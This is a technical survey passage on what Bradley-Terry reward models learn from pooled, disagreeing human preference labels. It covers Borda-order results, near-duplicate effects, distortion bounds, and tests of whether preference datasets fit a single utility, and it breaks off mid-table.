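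A better test would have both groups compare the same pairs. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a data set in which two lay raters and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of language-model answers. When the groups prefer opposite answers, a developer could explain the experts' reasons to the lay raters and ask them again. If the lay raters switch after learning that an answer contains a factual error, they probably already wanted accuracy, though some may only be deferring to the experts. If they understand the error and still prefer the answer, they value something else more than accuracy.

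## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn from pooled labels?

A developer can fit one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled labels of raters who differ in values or expertise, and the trained model will give every response a score. If no single utility fits the labels, the scores can't measure one. A condition that holds at the minimum of the training loss determines what they measure instead.

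### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose raters compare a and b n(a,b) times and choose a in a share p(a,b) of those comparisons. This pair contributes

-n(a,b) [ p(a,b) log s(d) + p(b,a) log s(-d) ]

to the total loss, where d = r(a) - r(b) and s is the logistic function. The slope of -log s(d) is s(d) - 1, and the slope of -log s(-d) is s(d). A small increase in r(a) therefore changes this part of the loss at the rate

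n(a,b) [ p(a,b) (s(d) - 1) + p(b,a) s(d) ] = n(a,b) [ s(d) - p(a,b) ].

Assume for now that every response has its own score, which can take any value. At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all the pairs that contain a, which gives

Σ n(a,b) s(r(a) - r(b)) = Σ n(a,b) p(a,b), summed over all b other than a.

For each response a, the right side of the equation is the number of comparisons a won, and the left side is the number the fitted model predicts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity to Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true. The totals match for any labels, but if the model is false, its predictions for individual pairs may not match the labels.

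The earlier example with two groups shows the difference. Sixty per cent of raters rank three responses a, b, c, and the other 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. With the same number of labels on each pair, the best fit puts b 0.31 above a, and a 1.24 above c.

| | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Total for a | 1.20 | 1.20 |
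| Total for b | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Total for c | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model gets every pair wrong by about 0.18, but it reproduces all three totals.

### The Borda order

When all pairs have the same number of labels, the totals determine the ranking. Divide the equation for a by that number, and add 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left side becomes f(r(a)), where

f(t) = Σ s(t - r(x)), summed over all responses x, including a.

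The function f is the same for every response and increases with t. One response therefore gets a higher score than another exactly when its average probability of beating the other options is higher. This average is called the *Borda score*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule was based on the same totals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this theorem for reward models whose labels depend on something the model does not observe, such as who the rater was. The theorem still holds if training also penalises large scores, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

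In the two-group example, the Borda scores are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. The model ranks b first, although 60 per cent of raters prefer a to both others. Those raters all put b second, and the other 40 per cent put a last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability. They also give the standard criticism that the Borda rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

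The next stage of training can magnify a small gap between scores. If a developer trains a language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point, then in the ideal case the new probability of each response is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(t r(y)),

where t is larger the less the developer penalises drift. With t = 10, the gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of producing b instead of a by about 21.

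Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand the rule may also have a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent claimed to rank the responses a, c, b, the Borda scores would be 0.6 for a, 0.5 for c and 0.4 for b, which would put their favourite, a, first.

### How the choice of pairs affects the ranking

The theorem assumes that the data cover all pairs equally. In the earlier three-group example, p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all 2/3. Every response has a Borda score of 1/2, so with equal coverage the model gives all three the same utility. Now suppose the developer collects no labels comparing c with a. The model can fit the other two pairs exactly by setting the utility of a log 2 higher than that of b, and the utility of b log 2 higher than that of c. It then ranks the responses a, b, c and predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer a to c, when only a third do. With the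 same raters, leaving out a against b would instead give the order b, c, a, and leaving out b against c would give c, a, b.

Some pairs can also appear more often than others, even when none are missing. Suppose the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, as they are when a language model generates both. Halpern and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks each response by its probability of beating a random draw from that distribution. In the two-group example, b beats c more often than a does, so b ranks higher relative to a when c is common. With the raters' preferences unchanged, the reward model ranks b above a only if c makes up more than a fifth of the responses, and ranks a above b if c's share is smaller.

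### When does the ranking match average utility?

Average utility is a natural standard for a compromise between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the Borda order can differ from the order by average utility, using the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but the students who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it.

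Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But if everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant loses 80 per cent of its comparisons, and its score is log 4, or about 1.39, lower than that of the answer without it.

Labels record which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as an identity in which a response's Borda score equals the average, over raters, of its position in each rater's own ranking. Moving from third place to second counts the same whether the benefit to the rater is tiny or huge. They note that this can be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

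Each rater's utility for a response can be written as the population average for that response plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average utilities if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, provided that two deviations can be arbitrarily close together. If a has a higher average than b, then a beats any third response at least as often as b does, because their deviations have the same distribution. Since a also beats b more than half the time, a has the higher Borda score. The grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because one answer gives most people a loss of 1 and a few people a gain of 10, while the other affects everyone equally.

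The same argument works for any labels that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because a then does at least as well as b against every third response. It therefore applies to raters who share one utility function but differ in reliability, if every pair goes to the same mix of raters.

The two orders can differ even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, as a counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows.

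| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A majority prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, and the averages follow the same order. But b beats c with probability 0.9, while a beats c with probability only 0.6, and this difference is enough for the Bradley-Terry model to rank b first.

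A simulation from the same paper shows more clearly how far apart the two orders can be. Each option is a number x between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone gets utility x. From 0.8 upwards, half the population gets 2x and the other half gets nothing, so the average utility is still x. But the Borda score is x + 0.1 below 0.8 and (x + 0.1)/2 above it, so it falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at that point. The option with the highest average utility, x = 1, has the same Borda score as x = 0.45. In the simulation, ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely matched the Borda scores.

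Pooling labels that follow different criteria has a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in predicting the more helpful response |
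|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the prompts, probably because that answer was often more helpful. But the researchers had made the conflict sharper than in the original data, where the prompt usually showed which criterion the raters had used and a reward model could learn to apply the right one. They removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

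### Near-duplicate responses

If the frequency of c can determine whether a or b ranks higher, so can adding a near-duplicate of c, which voting theorists call a *clone*. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of raters. Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with weights of 100, 10 and 1 from its best response to its worst. The rankings are a > b > c for 40 per cent of raters, c > a > b for 30 per cent and b > c > a for 30 per cent.

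| Response | Borda score | Borda score after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Since b beats c 64 per cent of the time and a beats c only 45 per cent of the time, adding a copy of c raises b's score relative to a's, and the model now ranks b first instead of a. Such copies are likely because language models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

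Removing exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to define. Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together, and a response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. In a unit square with responses at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9,1) removes most of the weight of its neighbour at (1,1), but lowers the other two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24.

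The learned order then follows a weighted Borda score, in which beating an unusual response counts for more. If c and its copy split c's original weight equally, the example returns to its original ranking. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if raters' utilities change smoothly across the space, adding a close enough copy changes every score by an arbitrarily small amount.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, with the same model playing three kinds of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicates put those that focused on art first. With the weights, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. This shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but they say that it does not show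 how often it occurs in practice. The method also needs a measure of similarity, and Halpern and colleagues note that its guarantee is only as good as that measure. Two answers that differ by a single "not" may be very similar by that measure even though a rater would see them as opposites.

### Choices among more than two responses

Comparing responses in pairs avoids a more severe form of this problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) studies what happens when raters pick their favourite from a longer list and the developer fits Luce's formula, which assumes IIA.

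Suppose 60 per cent of raters like one kind of message, 40 per cent like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. When raters compare one message of each kind, the popular kind gets 60 per cent of the choices, and the model correctly scores it log 1.5, or 0.41, higher. If raters instead choose from a list of two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, the two popular messages split their supporters, as in the red bus problem. They get 30 per cent each, while the third gets 40 per cent. Luce's formula fits these shares exactly if the less popular kind scores log(4/3), or 0.29, higher, which reverses the ranking.

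In their general result, n messages appear on each list, and each one independently belongs to the popular kind with probability q. The less popular kind gets the higher score if the share of raters who like the popular kind is below

(q - qⁿ) / (1 - qⁿ - (1 - q)ⁿ).

The threshold is the average proportion of popular messages on lists that contain both kinds, which is how often raters would choose a popular message from such lists if they chose at random. For pairs, it is always one half, so the majority wins. For longer lists, it rises with q, the probability that the language model produces the popular kind. For lists of four with q = 0.8, it is 0.66, so a kind of message that 60 per cent of people like would lose. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

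In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to be brief and GPT-4 more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who asked for an informative answer 70 per cent of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test cases. When each list had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time, but those choices were split among three responses, so each was chosen about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 response.

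Even pairs don't protect every training method. Some methods use the probability that the language model assigns to a response as its score. If a popular message scores 1.5 times as high as an unpopular one, the model should produce it 1.5 times as often. But if there are 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, the popular ones make up only 15/115, or 13 per cent, of its output. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

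### Reward models with shared parameters

When each response has its own score, as it has so far, and coverage is equal, the model always satisfies *Pareto optimality*, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to that response. So a wins at least as often as b against every third response, and a always beats b.

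A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, and training only adjusts the weights. The condition at the minimum then applies to each feature instead of each response, so a feature's predicted total among the chosen responses must equal its observed total. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that a large family of training losses, including the logistic loss, can violate Pareto optimality in this setting. Halpern and colleagues restate the proof and report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer models.

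An invented example shows how this can happen. Each response has two features, its length in hundreds of words and its number of correct facts. All raters value each fact at 0.1, but 80 per cent of them value each extra hundred words at 1, and the other 20 per cent value it at -1. The raters make no mistakes, and they label three pairs from different prompts equally often.

| How the first response differs from the second | Raters who prefer it | Fitted model's prediction |
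|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer | 80% | 70% |
| 400 words longer, with 20 more correct facts | 80% | 83% |
| One more correct fact | 100% | 48% |

The best weights are 0.83 for each hundred words and -0.09 for each fact, so the model penalises correct facts even though every rater likes them. With a positive weight on length, the model predicts much more agreement for a difference of 400 words than for a difference of 100. But the same 80 per cent of raters choose the longer response in both cases, and a negative weight on facts helps the model fit this. The unanimous labels push the weight on facts upward, but a difference of one fact affects the loss much less than a difference of 20.

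One repair is to count the unanimous labels more heavily. In this example, counting them twice is just enough, and raises the weight on facts to 0.005. Other data could need a much larger correction.

A related requirement, *majority consistency*, is that the scores follow the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking across all pairs. Bradley-Terry training can fail this even with free scores. In the two-group example, the majorities form the ranking a, b, c, but the model ranks b first. The fix in this case is to replace all the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, which gives the minority's labels no weight. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this to reduce noise. With free scores, training on the replaced labels gives the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority.

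Training on majority labels also works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as long as some set of weights agrees with every majority. Scaling up those weights brings the loss on the majority labels arbitrarily close to zero, while any weights that put a pair in the wrong order have a loss of at least log 2 on that pair. So if the penalty on large weights is weak enough, the learned weights will agree with every majority, including the unanimous ones. In the example, the weights for length and facts would both be positive. However, a majority of 51 per cent now counts as much as one of 99 per cent. The argument also doesn't cover cases where no set of weights agrees with all the majorities, such as when the majorities form a cycle.

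### How much average utility can training lose?

Pooled comparisons cannot in general reveal which response has the highest average utility, but they may still lead to a reasonably good one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a training method can lose. Its measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

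They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each rater i prefers a to b with probability s(k (uᵢ(a) - uᵢ(b))), with the same reliability k for everyone. Raters are then more likely to make mistakes when they care less, so the noise carries some information about how strongly they feel. For small k, s(kd) is close to 1/2 + kd/4. Averaging over raters gives

p(a,b) ≈ 1/2 + (k/4) × (average utility of a - average utility of b),

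and the Borda order is the order of average utility. This is the best case for standard training as a way of maximising average utility.

The college example shows how the advantage disappears as raters become more reliable. Dividing its units by ten puts it on the right scale. Then 20 per cent of users value the answer with the grant at 1 and the answer without it at 0, while the other 80 per cent value the answer without the grant at 0.1 and the answer with it at 0. The average values are 0.20 with the grant and 0.08 without it.

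| Reliability k | Comparisons won by the answer with the grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 42% |
| No mistakes | 20% |

When k is above about 5, the model scores the answer without the grant higher, which yields 0.08 instead of 0.20. At k = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 already chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time. Raising k further hardly changes that rater's choices, but it makes the weak preferences of the 80 per cent show up more clearly.

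No training method can avoid this problem entirely. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater provides only one label, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + exp(-k)) / (1 - exp(-k)).

This is 1.08 for k = 1, 2.53 for k = 5 and 5.00 for k = 10. The paper compares standard training, in which a developer fits a reward model and then optimises a language model against it, with *Nash learning*, which doesn't use reward scores and instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. The table gives the paper's results for large k.

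| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | at least about k, at most of order k² | at least exponential in k |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |

If drift is limited and the two responses in a comparison are not chosen independently, the distortion of standard training may be unbounded. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much utility standard training loses with typical raters. They show that its guarantee is weaker than that of Nash learning, and that the gap is largest when the developer limits drift, as developers normally do.

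All these results also depend on every rater being equally reliable. If some people choose more randomly than others, their strong preferences look weak. Suppose k is 5 for the 80 per cent in the college example but 0.5 for the students who need the grant. The answer with the grant then wins 43 per cent of its comparisons instead of 50 per cent, even though no one's utilities have changed.

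## Do real preference datasets fit a single utility?

Most datasets used to train reward models cannot show whether the raters share a utility function. A typical example is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, in which each conversation has two candidate responses and one label marking the better one. Because each conversation has only two responses and one label, the data cannot reveal a preference cycle or how often raters would choose each response.

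### What a test needs

If a dataset has only one labelled comparison per prompt and every response has its own score, some set of scores always fits the data perfectly, because each chosen response can score higher than its rival. A real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so it may fit badly, but this could just mean that the network lacks the relevant features. Suppose long responses win 60 per cent of their comparisons with short ones. The raters might split 60 to 40 on every prompt, or they might all prefer the long response on 60 per cent of prompts and the short one on the rest. These two cases look the same when each prompt has only one label.

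Three or more responses to the same prompt make cycles possible, but Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) point out in *LFQA-HP-1M* that this is not enough to test for them. If b has beaten both a and c, there is no cycle whichever of a and c wins. Most of the 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers in their dataset come from online forums, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. These comparisons can never form a cycle, because they come from numerical scores.

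Each pair also needs many labels, because with one random label per pair, three equally good responses form a cycle a quarter of the time. A humour dataset that Chawla and colleagues use has five labels per pair and 4,030 jokes, each in 14 pairs. If those pairs were random, only about 370 of the nearly 11 billion possible triples would have labels on all three pairs. Even for those triples, a true cycle with two-thirds majorities would show up as a majority cycle in the five labels per pair only about half the time, ignoring ties.

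Separating noise from disagreement also requires knowing who gave each label. Suppose 60 per cent of labels favour a over b. Labels from two different raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time. Two labels from the same rater also agree 52 per cent of the time if everyone has the same 60 per cent chance of choosing a, but they always agree if raters have fixed opinions and make no mistakes. The gap between same-rater and different-rater agreement measures stable disagreement.

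| What the data contain | What an analyst can test |
|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt, one label | Nothing, without assumptions that connect different prompts |
| Three or more responses, many labels on every pair | Triangle inequality, stochastic transitivity and the product rule for pooled labels |
| Many labels from each identified rater | Whether raters differ in stable ways |
| Repeated labels on the same pair from the same rater | How often raters contradict themselves |

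Differences in taste between raters can sometimes be detected without repeating questions. If some raters consistently choose the longer response across different prompts, and others consistently choose the shorter one, their tastes probably differ. The public datasets PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment identify raters, so they allow this kind of analysis.

### Splitting a reward model's loss

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how far pooled choices are from a Bradley-Terry model. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

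For each pair, let p be the pooled choice probability and q the reward model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart. The model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every p exactly. It splits into two parts:

average KL(p, q) = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q),

where KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 - p) log((1 - p)/(1 - q)), which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs that look alike, so only the average of p over those pairs matters for the second part. Dong and colleagues call the first part the *embedding loss* and the second the *agreement cost*.

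They illustrate this with three responses in a cycle, where each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. If the embedding cannot distinguish the first response from the third, p̃ is 1/2 for every pair. The embedding loss, averaged over the three pairs, is then 0.057, and the agreement cost is zero. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but the best Bradley-Terry model still gives them equal scores, so the agreement cost is 0.057.

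The agreement cost is closely related to the product rule. Let C be the sum of the log-odds around a triple. The predicted log-odds add up to zero, so they must miss the true ones by a total of C, and their squared errors must add up to at least C²/3. From this, Dong and colleagues derive that the average agreement cost is at least

m C² / 18,

where m is the smallest value of p̃(1 - p̃) among the three pairs. This assumes that the predictions are no more extreme than p̃. In the example, C is 2.08 and m is 2/9, so the bound is 0.053, close to the actual cost.

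Dong and colleagues applied the method to three real datasets. Jester contains ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into comparisons. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot dialogues. The researchers used existing language models to produce the embeddings. As they increased the number of dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in all three datasets.

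A rising agreement cost is weak evidence about the raters. An embedding that distinguishes nothing has an agreement cost of zero, so any departure from Bradley-Terry raises it, including one caused by sampling error. With ten options and ten labels per pair, sampling error produces an average agreement cost of about 0.04 even if Bradley-Terry is exactly true.

The agreement cost also does not measure disagreement between raters. In the earlier example, half the raters guess and the rest share one utility function, but the cost is about 0.0035 because the pooled curve is not logistic. The cost is zero for the 60 raters with fixed and conflicting rankings, because their pooled labels fit Bradley-Terry exactly.

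Dong and colleagues also report that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of embedding dimensions. Their theory assumes that each larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made. If so, a perfectly fitted model cannot do worse on the same data with a larger embedding, because it can give the newly separated responses equal scores. Any increase in total loss as dimensions are added must then come from how the scores were fitted, not from the preferences themselves.

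### Several rankings in human moral choices

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should hit. Chawla and colleagues took human choices between single pedestrians, who differed in traits such as age, sex and profession and in whether they were crossing legally. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models to the comparisons among 50 kinds of pedestrian:

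p(a,b) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 - αₖ) s(uₖ(a) - uₖ(b)) ], summed over the components k.

Component k has its own scores uₖ and accounts for a share πₖ of the comparisons. In a fraction αₖ of its comparisons, the choice is a coin toss. Their measure of how many components the data need is

exp( -Σ πₖ log πₖ ),

which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 3 if three components have equal weight. For the human choices it was 2.57, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.48 to 2.67.

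The largest component accounted for 59 per cent of comparisons, and its choices tended to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. In the second, with 26 per cent, choices tended to spare law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives and sacrifice children and pregnant women. The third, with the remaining 15 per cent, had a less clear pattern. If these components are real, differences in reliability cannot explain their conflicting rankings.

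The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The fit uses only the total number of wins on each pair, so it cannot be used to distinguish a population with two moral outlooks from people who each switch between them. In simulations where the true components were known, the method recovered up to four components well under most conditions. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise can also look like several components, and that they have no independent check on what the components mean. They report tests of strong stochastic transitivity and of predictions on held-out pairs only for language models. The human result therefore suggests several moral rankings but does not rule out other explanations.

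### Language models' own choices

The language-model results describe how one model chooses when asked repeatedly, not how human raters differ. Chawla and colleagues ordered the options by Borda score and calculated, for every triple a, b, c in that order, how far p(a,c) fell below the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c). They averaged these shortfalls, counting a triple as zero if it had none. They then simulated choices whose probabilities depended only on differences in Borda score, to see how large an average shortfall sampling error could produce. The simulation approximates a model with one score per option, and does so best when the scores are not too spread out.

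The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated one for every model and task reported, even when the prompt wording and option order stayed fixed. The excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. On held-out pairs, mixtures usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives.

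Mixtures do not explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B violated strong transitivity on the moral dilemmas, but its fitted mixture had only one component, and a mixture with one component cannot produce such violations.

Extra components can also reflect mistakes rather than values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two components with a combined weight of 41 per cent ranked Denver third, while the largest component ranked it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest American city. A component in human data could similarly come from a shared misconception.

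Jahan and colleagues also tested language models as judges of long answers. The models' judgments were cyclic in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. These rates do not measure how often human raters' judgments are cyclic.

### Looking for hidden disagreement in HH-RLHF

An early attempt, from 2023, to detect conflicts in data with only one label per pair is *distributional preference learning*. Instead of one score, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a distribution of utilities. In one version, the distribution for response a is normal with mean m(a) and variance v(a), and the predicted choice probability is

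p(a,b) = Φ( (m(a) - m(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If a's mean is 2 higher than b's and both variances are 1, a wins 92 per cent of the time. If b's variance is 9 instead, a wins only 74 per cent of the time. The network can therefore learn that a kind of response divides opinion if its results are closer to even than its mean would suggest. A second version does not assume a normal curve, and spreads each response's probability over a fixed set of utility values.

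The measure of hidden disagreement is

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

A value of 1 means that the response's text explains all the variation in utility. Lower values mean that something else affects utility, such as who the rater was or which criterion they applied.

| Training labels | r², normal version | r², fixed-values version |
|---|---|---|
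| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined labels, so the method detected the conflict without being given information about its cause. But the hidden factor was the criterion for judging, not the rater, and the researchers had artificially sharpened the conflict. The r² for a single criterion is hard to interpret. On the same helpfulness labels, the estimated share of variation due to hidden factors is 11 per cent in one version and 37 per cent in the other. These hidden factors include ordinary mistakes as well as differences in values.

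The normal version, which draws the utilities of different responses independently, allows violations of strong transitivity. But it cannot represent a majority cycle, because the response with the higher mean utility always wins a majority, and this limit matters for testing.

The distributions can still be useful in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by a cautious estimate, the utility it exceeds with 99 per cent probability. With the fixed-values version, the harmful response scored higher on 13.4 per cent of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1 per cent without the cautious estimate, while accuracy in predicting the more helpful response stayed at 66.2 per cent. With the normal version, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent and accuracy from 68.4 to 66.4 per cent. On jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels did worse than both cautious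 versions but better than either version without the cautious estimate.

### How stable are differences between raters?

More direct evidence comes from datasets that identify raters, although some contain classifications instead of preferences. In VariErr, four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that one annotator chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. All four judged the same sentences, so the material cannot explain the difference.

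*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in VariErr into parts due to the item, the annotator, the relationship between annotators who judge one another's labels, and noise in individual judgments. Annotators' stable habits contributed heavily to the disagreement, as did which annotator was judging whose label. Item difficulty did not account for most of the disagreement, and some noise remained.

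The paper proposes a practical rule based on this division. If most variation comes from the items, and ambiguous items reliably produce more errors, the analyst can reasonably assume that each item has one correct answer. If most variation comes from the annotators and their relationships, the analyst should model annotators individually.

Both papers analyse the same four annotators, so they are not independent evidence about raters in general. An annotator may also choose "neutral" often because they have a strict idea of what follows from a sentence, rather than because their values differ. Raters who choose the better of two responses have no neutral category to overuse, so this kind of disagreement may be less common in preference data.

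PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, concerns values more directly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. A ratio of 1 means the person is no more consistent within themes than chance. The average ratio was clearly below 1 (t = -15.29, p < 0.001), so people generally had some consistent attitude to each theme.

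The ratios varied continuously, with no separate groups of good and bad raters, so removing a few careless people would not remove the noise. But a low ratio does not show that people disagree. If everyone considers weapons more harmful than insults, each person's ratings will vary less within those themes than across them. To find stable disagreement, an analyst would have to subtract each item's average rating and check whether people still differ consistently.

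### Does one score predict well enough?

A single score may still predict choices well even if no single utility explains them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on up to 26 million comparisons with only the Bradley-Terry loss. They report that the best of these beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Among reward models derived from Gemma-2-27B, the versions with modified loss functions also had lower average scores than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models. These results suggest that better data can matter more than a more complicated loss.

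The success is weaker evidence about whether raters share a utility function. Human annotators followed a strict protocol with guidelines for each pair, which left less room for their own values. For most of the data, reward models then selected which existing labels to keep without another check. This process probably favours comparisons that a single score can predict.

One of the benchmarks, PPE Preference, consists of real human preferences. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters predicted 70.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for GPT-4o. In Jahan and colleagues' data on long answers, several very different methods also came close to 70 per cent:

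| Method | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Formula based on nine qualities, such as completeness and coherence | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 68.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.4% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the data | 66.4% |

Such accuracy figures can't be interpreted on their own, because disagreement among raters limits how accurate any prediction can be. If raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, a model given the exact choice probabilities but not the rater's identity is right at most 70 per cent of the time, on average. An accuracy of 70 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible, or it could be poor if raters agree on most pairs. Collecting several labels for each test pair would show which is the case.

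Even reaching this limit would not show that the raters share a utility function. The pooled choices of the 60 raters with conflicting rankings have probabilities of 3/5, 2/3 and 3/4. The correct Bradley-Terry model predicts 67 per cent of these choices, and no model that ignores the rater can do better, but a model given each rater's ranking would predict them all. When majority preferences form a cycle, a single score also does worse than the best model that ignores the rater. For the three equal groups, always predicting the majority's choice is right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the best single ranking.

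## Can the raters' separate utilities be recovered from their labels?

A model given each rater's ranking could predict labels that no single score can. But developers often have only the pooled labels, and many different populations of raters can produce the same pooled labels.

When raters split 50/50 on every pair of responses, they may all be guessing, or they may form two camps with opposite rankings. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers another possibility, that a forced choice between two responses prevents raters from giving answers such as "no difference".

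Assuming a formula for the choices does not remove the ambiguity. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give each rater a list of weights β on known features of a response, and assume that each rater's choices follow Bradley-Terry. If half the raters have weights β and the other half have -β, a pair whose scores differ by d for the first half gives

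p(a,b) = ½ s(d) + ½ s(-d) = ½.

This holds for every pair and every β, so the labels don't show which features divide the raters or how much the raters care about them.

### Two populations with the same choices

Larger menus help identify the share of raters who hold each ranking. With three responses, the choice probabilities for all menus determine these shares, but with four they may not, as Peter Fishburn showed with an example published in 1998. Turansick's *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) builds on this example to prove a general theorem.

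| | First population | Second population |
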